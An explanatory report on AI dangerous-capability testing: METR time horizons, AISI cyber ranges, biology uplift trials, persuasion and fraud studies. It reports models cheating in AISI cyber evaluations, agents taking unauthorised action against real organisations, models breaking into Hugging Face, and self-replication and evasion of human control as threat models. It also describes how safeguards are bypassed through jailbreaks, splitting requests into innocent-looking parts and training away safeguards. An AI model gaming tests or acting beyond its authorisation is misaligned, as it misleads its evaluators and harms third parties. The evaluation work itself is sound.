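METR uses the time horizon in risk assessments, although, like a general benchmark, it ranks models, tracks progress and mostly covers ordinary software work. It is relevant to risk because the harms METR worries about would require an AI to carry out a long series of connected actions. Kwa and colleagues give as examples an AI that develops weapons of mass destruction by itself and one that copies itself and adapts outside human control. A model that fails at tasks that take a human more than an hour is unlikely to do either, even if it has extensive knowledge.

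METR's safety margin for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also depended on a scale in hours, since a percentage score would be hard to project in the same way. If a model has a four-hour horizon and the danger begins at 32 hours, the gap is three doublings. Closing that gap would take 21 months at the original rate and about 11 months at the latest one, so an error in the trend affects how often testers need to repeat the assessment.

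The 80% horizon is more relevant than the 50% horizon for harms that depend on reliability, such as self-replication. If one success is enough to cause harm, even the 50% horizon may understate the danger, because a model can sometimes complete much longer tasks. For example, by METR's formula, a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a β of 1 would complete a 36-hour task one time in ten. This prediction is weak if the suite has few tasks that long.

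Some of the criticisms also matter less when assessing danger. Maintainers' objections to a program's style are largely irrelevant, because an attacker can steal data with untidy code. Task messiness matters more, because a defender trying to stop an attack makes the task much less predictable than anything in METR's suite.

METR's November 2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied on the argument that a 20-hour horizon is too short for self-replication or a tenfold speed-up of AI research. A year later, the best models could complete tasks that take people about a working week, so METR can no longer use that argument to rule out either ability in the newest models. This does not show that the models have these abilities, since METR's tasks are tidier than self-replication or AI research would be.

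## How does AISI test the ability to carry out cyberattacks?

AISI tests hacking ability with narrow tasks and cyber ranges. A narrow task tests one skill in a self-contained setup, often as a capture-the-flag challenge. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where an agent must carry out a whole attack, deciding what to do next and recovering when something fails. AISI can run many narrow tasks to find out which skills a model has. Ranges take much more work to build and run, but they more closely resemble the attacks that governments worry about.

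### One skill at a time

The narrow suite covers skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws, attacking websites, breaking weak encryption and reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its original code). AISI sorts the tasks into four levels by the experience a person would typically need. The full suite has 96 tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes the 70 that AISI uses to compare new models with older ones.

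| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little knowledge of security, like a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The levels connect the scores to a threat model in which attackers use AI for expertise they lack. A model that passes only apprentice tasks is of little use to a professional criminal, but people with far less experience might get expert skills from a model that passes expert tasks. The expert score is imprecise because there are only eight expert tasks, so each one is worth 12.5 percentage points.

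In late 2023, models passed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks. Two years later, the best ones passed half, according to UK AISI's trends report. The Decoder reports that no model had passed an expert task before April 2025. A correct flag doesn't always prove skill, because AISI has found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### How the tasks got too short

AISI also uses METR's time-horizon method to plot progress on the narrow suite. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It focuses on the 80% horizon, which for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes with the usual limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

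In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. The first rate would multiply the horizon by about 2.8 in a year, and the second by about 5.9. Some of the change may come from the different periods covered. The 4.7-month trend starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while AISI's published chart from late 2025 goes back to early 2023.

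Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not say by how much, because it did not have enough long tasks to find the length at which the models would start to fail. Its longest task would take a person 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview passed all six every time. GPT-5.5 passed five every time, and also passed the sixth after AISI removed the token limit.

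The narrow suite had therefore saturated at the top, like many general benchmarks before it. In May, AISI said that success rates without the token limit were too high to calculate a horizon. AISI later reported a horizon of about 14 hours with 50 million tokens. That is longer than any task in the suite in May, so the figure probably depends on extrapolation.

The trend up to February is better supported. The doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out, and AISI calculated a similar figure of 4.2 months from METR's software results. But AISI declined to say whether the two newer models were the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

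### The Last Ones

The 32-step attack that AISI used to test Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 takes place in a simulated network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines in four separate sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to explore it, then take over all of it. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each run is limited to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

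With only one try at each step, an agent would need about a 96% chance of success at each of the 32 steps to complete three attacks in ten (0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.963). Real agents can retry a failed step, so they don't have to be this reliable on each try, but they have to notice the failure, think of another approach and have enough tokens left to try it.

AISI counts how many steps the agent completes, averages this over ten runs and plots it against the number of tokens used. This lets AISI compare models that never finish and see where each one gets stuck. For example, an open-weight model called GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The plot doesn't show whether a model stalled because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it is bad at following a long plan.

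Models improved later and more suddenly on ranges than on narrow tasks. In its trends report of December 2025, AISI gave results for the first three of nine flags in one range, which it tested separately instead of as a chain. Models were getting better at capturing the easiest flag but rarely captured the other two. In March 2026, AISI published a study of seven models on The Last Ones and a second range, Cooling Tower, and none completed either. A month later, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

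GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the longer attack, succeeding in two of ten runs. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that it did better than Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks. A difference of one run in ten is far too small to rank the two models on that attack.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower in three of ten, which no model had done before. AISI concluded that its estimates can change noticeably between versions of the same model. The Cooling Tower result supports this better than the rise from three to six on The Last Ones, because chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally good.

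By August, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, the best two of them six and seven times out of ten, so AISI needed a harder test.

### Zero Energy

The Last Ones contains an attack path that its designers planted on purpose, so a path certainly exists even if an agent fails to find it. AISI planted no path in Zero Energy, a range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI also followed many standard defensive practices and had experts review the design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the aim is to find out whether models can discover and exploit an attack path by themselves in such a network.

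AISI built the Zero Energy cyber range with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its security. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own system of accounts and permissions. Security software runs on the machines, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and administrators use a dedicated workstation. AISI gives the agent no username or password, only the goal of gaining administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section.

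AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Complete attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the most widely quoted figures, 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50, come from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run.

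Twelve successes in a row are much stronger evidence than three in ten. The lowest success rate consistent with twelve out of twelve at 95% confidence is about 78% (0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78), so GPT-6.2 Astra can attack this particular network reliably. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are less informative, because AISI says the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, and because it was one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face in July.

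AISI was especially struck that the Astra models got in through "original and experimental security research", in which they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. Part of the reason may be that agents need less original research when a planted route is available. But GPT-5.6 Sol had the same need in Zero Energy and failed, so the newer models do seem to have gained an important ability.

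AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and intended it to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it. The five-hour attack doesn't show that AI did months of human work, as some news coverage implied by comparing the two times, because AISI spent the five months building the test. A fair comparison would need human experts to attack the same network. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference.

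### What a simulated network leaves out

The tests' biggest omission is a team defending the network. In The Last Ones, an agent can set off any number of alarms without consequences. Zero Energy has automatic security software, but no human or AI team that investigates suspicious activity and shuts the intruder out. The results therefore don't show whether a model could stay hidden, keep its access or do lasting damage in a network with active defenders.

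Models seem to be improving faster at breaking into systems than at staying hidden. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate groups of tasks. The average success rate rose from 94% for Sol to 100% for Astra on simulated network attacks, and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws. On evasion, it rose only from 51% to 52%. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it had not managed to attack fully hardened targets.

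That last finding seems to conflict with the Zero Energy result. "Hardened" probably means different things in the two tests, and the token budgets and scaffolds may have differed too. The machines in AISI's network also lacked the latest security updates, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work well inside the simulation.

A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world. AISI describes this as similar to starting with a foothold inside the network. In the next version, it plans to test attackers with and without this foothold separately, which should show how much the mistake helped.

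Other differences from a real company make an attack harder. Zero Energy has no employees to deceive, no cloud services and none of the forgotten old equipment that builds up in most organisations, so there are fewer ways in. The models had no internet access, which is a sensible precaution because agents in another AISI cyber test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A real attacker could use the internet, improve the scaffold or step in when the agent got stuck. AISI therefore calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

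Human security teams vary so much that it is hard to say how much one would change the outcome. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports on simulated attacks on two organisations by human experts working for CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. The experts gained control over the central account systems of both organisations. One security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, while the other noticed nothing.

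A good security team would have many hours to notice an attack as slow as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. But at $168 per success, an attacker could afford to try many companies until one failed to notice. The Zero Energy result is therefore strong evidence of danger to small organisations with decent software and no monitoring, but much weaker evidence about a bank with a security team on duty all night. In May, AISI said it was working on ranges with active defences, which would give better evidence about the bank.

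### What can the public do with these models?

AISI tested the three OpenAI models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI uses in public. The results show what the models can do, and AISI says the results do not reflect how the models perform with the safeguards on. An ordinary customer who asked GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a company would probably get a refusal.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for riskier cybersecurity help. Only approved security specialists can use a version that refuses less, and OpenAI monitors its use. OpenAI reports that in tests with jailbreaks, the earlier GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could keep rewording a request until it worked, but a long attack needs many requests, and monitoring may catch a user who keeps trying.

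AISI's jailbreak tests are a reason not to rely completely on safeguards. By December 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had tested. The best protected systems took its experts hours to jailbreak, but developers had concentrated their strongest defences on biological misuse. Without a run of Zero Energy with the safeguards on, nobody can say how much of the models' ability a determined criminal could use.

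According to Epoch AI's summary, sceptics of these evaluations argue that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its spring launch did not lead to a cyber catastrophe. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects disaster as soon as a model passes a test. It is weaker evidence that the models lack the ability, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards, criminals need time to adopt new tools, and victims may not discover a break-in for months, if ever.

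### How far behind are open-weight models?

Safeguards offer much less protection when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then remove the refusals and run the model where nobody is monitoring it. AISI therefore measures how long open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones, which is roughly how long defenders have to prepare.

To estimate the gap, AISI finds a closed model with a similar score and counts the months between the two release dates. In July 2026, it found that GLM-5.2 was about as good on narrow tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI put the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It treats the range result as weaker evidence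 because it has so few ranges.

The open models were also cheaper to run. A full 100-million-token run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's model got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a narrow task, and AISI got past this by asking again.

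AISI did its next test in July 2026 with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government body that tests AI models. They assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. The two countries' institutes had already worked together in late 2024, when they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

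UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Average steps in The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 11 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 17 of 32 |
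| Leading US models | 76% | 28.5 of 32 |

*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the average for the US models on ExploitBench. The difference was even larger at the most serious level, where an exploit lets the attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never reached that level, while the leading US models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

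Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, which Claude Opus 4.6 had never done, but their average progress was almost the same, at 17 and 16 steps respectively. Because Opus 4.6 came out in February, AISI's method of matching scores puts Kimi K3 about five months behind on this range. A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in capability if the leading models are improving quickly.

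The testers switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. They did not need to do this for Kimi K3, whose own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The comparison of abilities is reasonable, but it understates how much more help an ordinary user could get from Kimi K3 than from the public versions of the US models.

Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new ranges with better security than The Last Ones. One of them, Doing Life, is a small company network with real-time antivirus software on every machine. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed it in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight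 Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) reports that each successful Kimi run cost about $42.

Ten attempts are too few to establish that two models are equally good, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The similar results on all three ranges make the comparison more convincing, and AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same.

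Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, although Moonshot had tried to make it less dangerous by reducing its ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). AISI tested the model as released, but someone with the weights could try to train that ability back in, so the model's full potential may be higher than AISI measured.

Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, solved Zero Energy in every completed run. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, an open-weight model with similar ability would arrive between January and April 2027. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate of this gap whether open models would match the large jumps that closed models had made that spring, but Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a model from just after those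 jumps within about five months.

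## How is help to a person attempting harm measured?

The agents in AISI's cyber ranges attacked networks by themselves, but some harms require a person to do things that a language model can only explain, such as growing cells. For these harms, testers try to measure uplift, the improvement in a person's performance caused by access to a model.

UK AISI measures uplift by comparing people who can use a model with a control group who have only the internet. An attacker would have the internet anyway, so the comparison shows what the model adds. Ideally, researchers assign people to the groups at random. If people chose for themselves, the most capable might prefer to use AI, and their success would make the model look more helpful than it was. METR has also run trials with software developers and researchers, but those studied AI's effect on their work.

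### Calculating uplift

Suppose 50 people get an AI model and another 50 get only the internet. Four people in the AI group finish the task, and two in the internet group do. Researchers can express the uplift as a difference or as a ratio:

difference = success rate with AI − success rate without AI = 8% − 4% = 4 percentage points

ratio = success rate with AI / success rate without AI = 8% / 4% = 2

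The difference in success rates is better for estimating extra harm. If 1,000 people attempted the task, a difference of 4 percentage points would mean about 40 more successes. The ratio makes it easier to compare tasks of different difficulty.

It would be rash to conclude from this trial that AI doubles the success rate. If one AI user had failed and one more internet user had succeeded, the groups would have tied. The standard approximation for the uncertainty works on the logarithm of the ratio:

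standard error = √(1/4 − 1/50 + 1/2 − 1/50) ≈ 0.84

95% confidence interval = 2 × e^(±1.96 × 0.84) ≈ 0.4 to 10

The trial is therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate by more than half or multiplying it by ten. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/2, which depend on the number of successes. With 1,000 people in each group but still only four and two successes, the interval would be just as wide. With 40 and 20 successes among 500 people in each group, it would narrow to about 1.2 to 3.4. A trial of a task that hardly anyone can finish therefore needs very many participants.

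### AISI's chemistry and biology tests

The AISI tests that need the fewest resources involve no human user and look much like general benchmarks. AISI has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, covering experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and general knowledge. People with PhDs or equivalent professional experience averaged 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

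In 2022, the best models scored about 40% lower than the biology experts. They overtook the experts in early 2024, and by late 2025 they scored up to 60% higher. These differences are relative, so 60% above a baseline of 38% is about 61%. Progress in chemistry came later. AISI warns that a model needs far more than knowledge to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give, so the institute also tests skills closer to practical help.

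One of these is writing protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. Grading models mark each protocol from 1 to 10 against a rubric, and a score below 5 means at least one essential part is missing. UK AISI checked some protocols in a real laboratory to see whether the rubric scores were reliable. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. A model writes a protocol in seconds, while a human expert needs several hours.

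AISI also gives agents search tools and scientific software and asks them to design plasmids, circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. By late 2025, agents could find the necessary sequences in online databases from general instructions, but they struggled to complete a design. For example, they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

Even a good protocol can go wrong in the laboratory, so AISI asks models troubleshooting questions about common problems with experiments. Experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 every leading model AISI tested did so. The best scored almost 90% higher than the experts. Some questions include a photograph and imitate a novice asking for help, perhaps about a contaminated dish. Models did much worse than experts on these questions until mid-2025, when some overtook them.

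None of these scores measures uplift, because the model answers alone. In one study, UK AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol for recovering a virus from genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The 4.7 is a ratio of odds, so the success rate rose by a smaller factor. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.2, which is a success rate of 54%, or 2.7 times as high. The lower end of the interval is still well above 1, so this is good evidence that AI helps people write protocols.

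The most expensive studies put novices in a laboratory. AISI reports that novices with access to a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Its trends report gives no success rates for these studies and no comparison with a control group. The link between heavier use and success is also weak evidence that the model helped, because the most determined participants may have both asked more questions and worked harder.

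### Trials with novices

The research organisation Active Site ran the largest published laboratory trial between June and August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Luca Righetti, one of the paper's two senior authors, works at METR.

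The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models.

Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

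The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group completed them (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio was 0.79, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

The result is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

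The results for single tasks and individual steps were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 69% grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55% of the internet group. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, even on a one-sided test that looked only for a benefit. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

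*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a computer-based study, found a much larger effect. Novices worked on eight sets of questions and computing problems related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline.

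This study has weaknesses that the laboratory trial did not. Ten people answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, and they alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned to groups. The comparison with experts also favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

| Study | What people had to produce | Effect of AI, compared with the internet alone | 95% interval |
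|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | A feasible written protocol | 4.7 times the odds | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Correct answers and working computer designs | 4.16 times the accuracy | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Hong and colleagues | Three completed laboratory tasks | 0.79 times the success rate | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Hong and colleagues, pooled | A typical laboratory task | 1.42 times the success rate | 0.74 to 2.62 |

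The table mixes different measures, so the effects are only roughly comparable in size. But the computer-based study and the laboratory trial used models from the same generation, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot explain the gap between their results. The most likely explanation is that AI helps much more with answering questions on a computer than with laboratory work.

### Why knowledge scores may overstate practical help

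Experts usually write the questions in biology benchmarks and use the right technical terms. Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice a wrong answer. The computer-based study supports this. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using the same models, so the novices were failing to get the best answers or to use them.

Some laboratory skills are also hard to put into words. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what careful technique or a healthy dish of cells looks like. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI began to rate it as less helpful, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Unlike AISI's studies, the trial found no clear link between how much people used AI and whether they succeeded in growing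 cells.

General benchmarks may leave out the confusing parts of laboratory work. OpenAI notes in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) that existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, while everyday work involves failed experiments and conflicting observations. Scientists seem to notice the difference. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that researchers use AI a lot, but it helps them less in the laboratory.

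Newer models still have trouble deciding what to do next in research. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well and did much better with a one-sentence hint, so they had the knowledge but did not apply it. However, the criteria were based on each laboratory's own decision, so they may have penalised some reasonable alternatives.

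### How much do hands-on skills matter?

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, disputes a conclusion that readers might draw from the laboratory trial, that inexperience will stop most would-be attackers whatever AI tells them. The researchers distinguish basic skills, such as handling liquids accurately, from expert judgement. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They argue that people who rely on inexperience as a barrier often treat these as one skill, and that some of the rarest expertise may be unnecessary for a dangerous result.

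The trial gives this argument partial support. More than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells, far more than the researchers expected. But fewer than 7% of either group completed all three core tasks, even in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project. A real attacker would have to do all of this, but might have more than eight weeks.

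Bad advice from the models was another reason for the low success rate. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed the DNA assembly task with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, an American research organisation. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to make a plan using only computer analysis. The original data suggested that 56 people in the AI group had made a correct plan. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, so a lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle.

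The researchers read the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 people had used a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, so poor planning had caused many of the failures previously blamed on laboratory skill. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people with bad plans might have failed at the bench anyway. Those who planned well may also have been more capable overall, in which case 41% would overstate the others' chance of success with a workable plan.

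### Do trials describe outdated models?

The reanalysis also supports the common objection that laboratory trials are out of date by the time anyone can use their results. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out six months later. Participants had access to GPT-5 only in the last few weeks of the trial. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they handle badly written questions better. A new trial might therefore find more uplift.

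This is a good reason not to use the 2025 result as evidence that the models of late 2026 are safe. Hong and colleagues also caution against treating it as a worst-case estimate. But nobody has shown that the newer models would enable novices to succeed, because the reanalysis tested advice without putting new people in a laboratory.

An old trial can still help show which obstacles better models are likely to remove. Better advice can fix a bad plan, and apparently already has, but it may do less to fix clumsy technique when people learn the skill best by watching someone else. Testers can run question sets on every new model and use occasional trials to check how well the scores predict practical success. If they record each step of a trial, they can also learn from participants who never finish.

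### Rebuilding restricted biological tools

AI can also help with biology by building other AI systems. Scientists use specialised biological AI tools to predict protein structures and design new molecules. Some developers keep part of a tool secret or allow only approved users to run it, to protect their business or prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that these restrictions may fail if an agent can reconstruct the tool from public information.

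*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could build its own version of each of three tools: ProteinMPNN, which finds protein sequences that should fold into a chosen shape; RFdiffusion3, which generates molecular structures; and a closed-source tool for designing molecules. AISI built the test with SecureBio and published it in October. The agent gets training data, a limited description of the tool, and a fixed amount of time and computing power. It has to design, program and train its version without internet access. The testers vary how much information the agent receives and score its version on unseen data.

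Leading agents could reproduce some of the tools well but had limited success with a highly complex one. The testers found moderate evidence that agents had memorised parts of the published tools, which would make the scores for those tools a less reliable guide to how agents would perform on a tool whose code has never been public. The agents also received suitable training data, which an attacker might struggle to obtain.

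This test examines an assumption behind access restrictions, that people who cannot get a tool will have to do without it. The results suggest that restricting access to a tool is not always enough, and that developers also need to be careful about what they publish. The test does not measure uplift, because it has no human participants or control group.

Removing dangerous material from a tool's training data has a similar weakness. In another study published the same day, AISI found that this filtering worked for openly available protein models, but that further training might undo it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents' programming ability makes such filtering less secure, and recommends checking the identity of people who want to use powerful biological tools. *ReproBAIT* suggests that identity checks will work best for tools too complex,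 or too poorly documented in public, for an agent to rebuild.

### Persuasion

Persuasion studies measure the possible victim instead of the attacker. Researchers ask people for their views on a political issue, let some of them discuss it with a model, and then ask again. The effect is the average change in attitude compared with a control group. Every participant gives a numerical answer, so researchers aren't left with only a handful of successes to analyse.

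AISI says its large experiments on political persuasion were published in *Science* on 4 December 2025. To isolate the effect of a model's size, the researchers gave open-source models of different sizes the same conversational training. Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model specifically to persuade made more difference than making it larger. Small open-source models with this training could rival larger, more expensive ones. Testing only the biggest companies' models could therefore miss a persuasive model that somebody had trained cheaply.

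Models were most persuasive when instructed to fill the conversation with facts that the listener could supposedly check. This instruction also made them less accurate, according to UK AISI. The lower accuracy would reduce a model's score on a general truthfulness benchmark, but the persuasion test shows why someone running a propaganda campaign might accept it.

These results do not show that ordinary chatbot use misleads voters. AISI surveyed almost 2,500 British voters and found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to about 13% of eligible voters, had researched election topics with AI in the week before the 2024 general election. In randomised trials, using AI and searching the internet increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones to almost the same extent. AISI notes that other researchers have reached different conclusions.

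The two sets of findings are compatible, because a model trained or told to change someone's mind behaves differently from one that people use to look things up. It is less clear how well the persuasion results apply to real campaigns, because the participants had agreed to a conversation, whereas a campaign would first have to get people's attention. A changed survey answer also may not lead to a changed vote.

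### Fraud and cybercrime

Fraud is difficult to study from real cases because criminals hide it and reports often don't identify the AI model used, as AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* explains. AISI therefore worked with law enforcement and policy experts to create tests based on romance scams, CEO impersonation and identity theft.

In *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues describe tests that use a series of connected requests, because a fraudster needs help with many stages of a crime and can build on earlier answers. A model might refuse to plan an entire scam but still help with enough of its parts for the fraudster to carry it out.

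In February 2026, Mai and colleagues reported that current models gave minimal practical help with complex crimes. Open-weight models gave substantially more after someone trained away their safeguards. Splitting a criminal request into innocent-looking questions got more help than asking openly or using a jailbreak.

The second and third findings complicate the first. If removing safeguards or rewording a request produces much more help, some of the low scores must reflect refusals rather than inability. The reassuring result therefore applies best to criminals who directly ask a model with safeguards. It also covers only text, so it is weak evidence about frauds that depend on an imitated voice or face.

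## How does METR assess whether AI can speed up AI research?

METR treats AI as potentially dangerous even when it helps people who mean no harm, such as the researchers building the next model, because of how fast AI could then progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* explains that, according to some economic models, agents that automate AI research could achieve in months what would take many years at the current rate. Companies might then build models that can attack networks or evade human control before anyone has tested them properly or prepared defences.

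A faster pace would also make other safety evidence go out of date sooner. If testers judge that a model is six months of progress away from a dangerous ability, doubling the pace would cut that to three months.

Test scores alone are a poor guide to this risk, because a company's progress also depends on how its researchers use a model, how much computing power they have for experiments and which parts of their work remain slow. METR began with a benchmark, then ran trials with people, and by late 2026 was analysing a company's internal records.

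### From RE-Bench to trials with people

METR's main early test of AI research ability was RE-Bench, published in November 2024. Its seven machine learning problems include making a training script run faster. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 human experts and compared them with attempts by agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview.

With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts narrowly beat the agents, and with a total of 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, but they gained less from extra time than the experts did.

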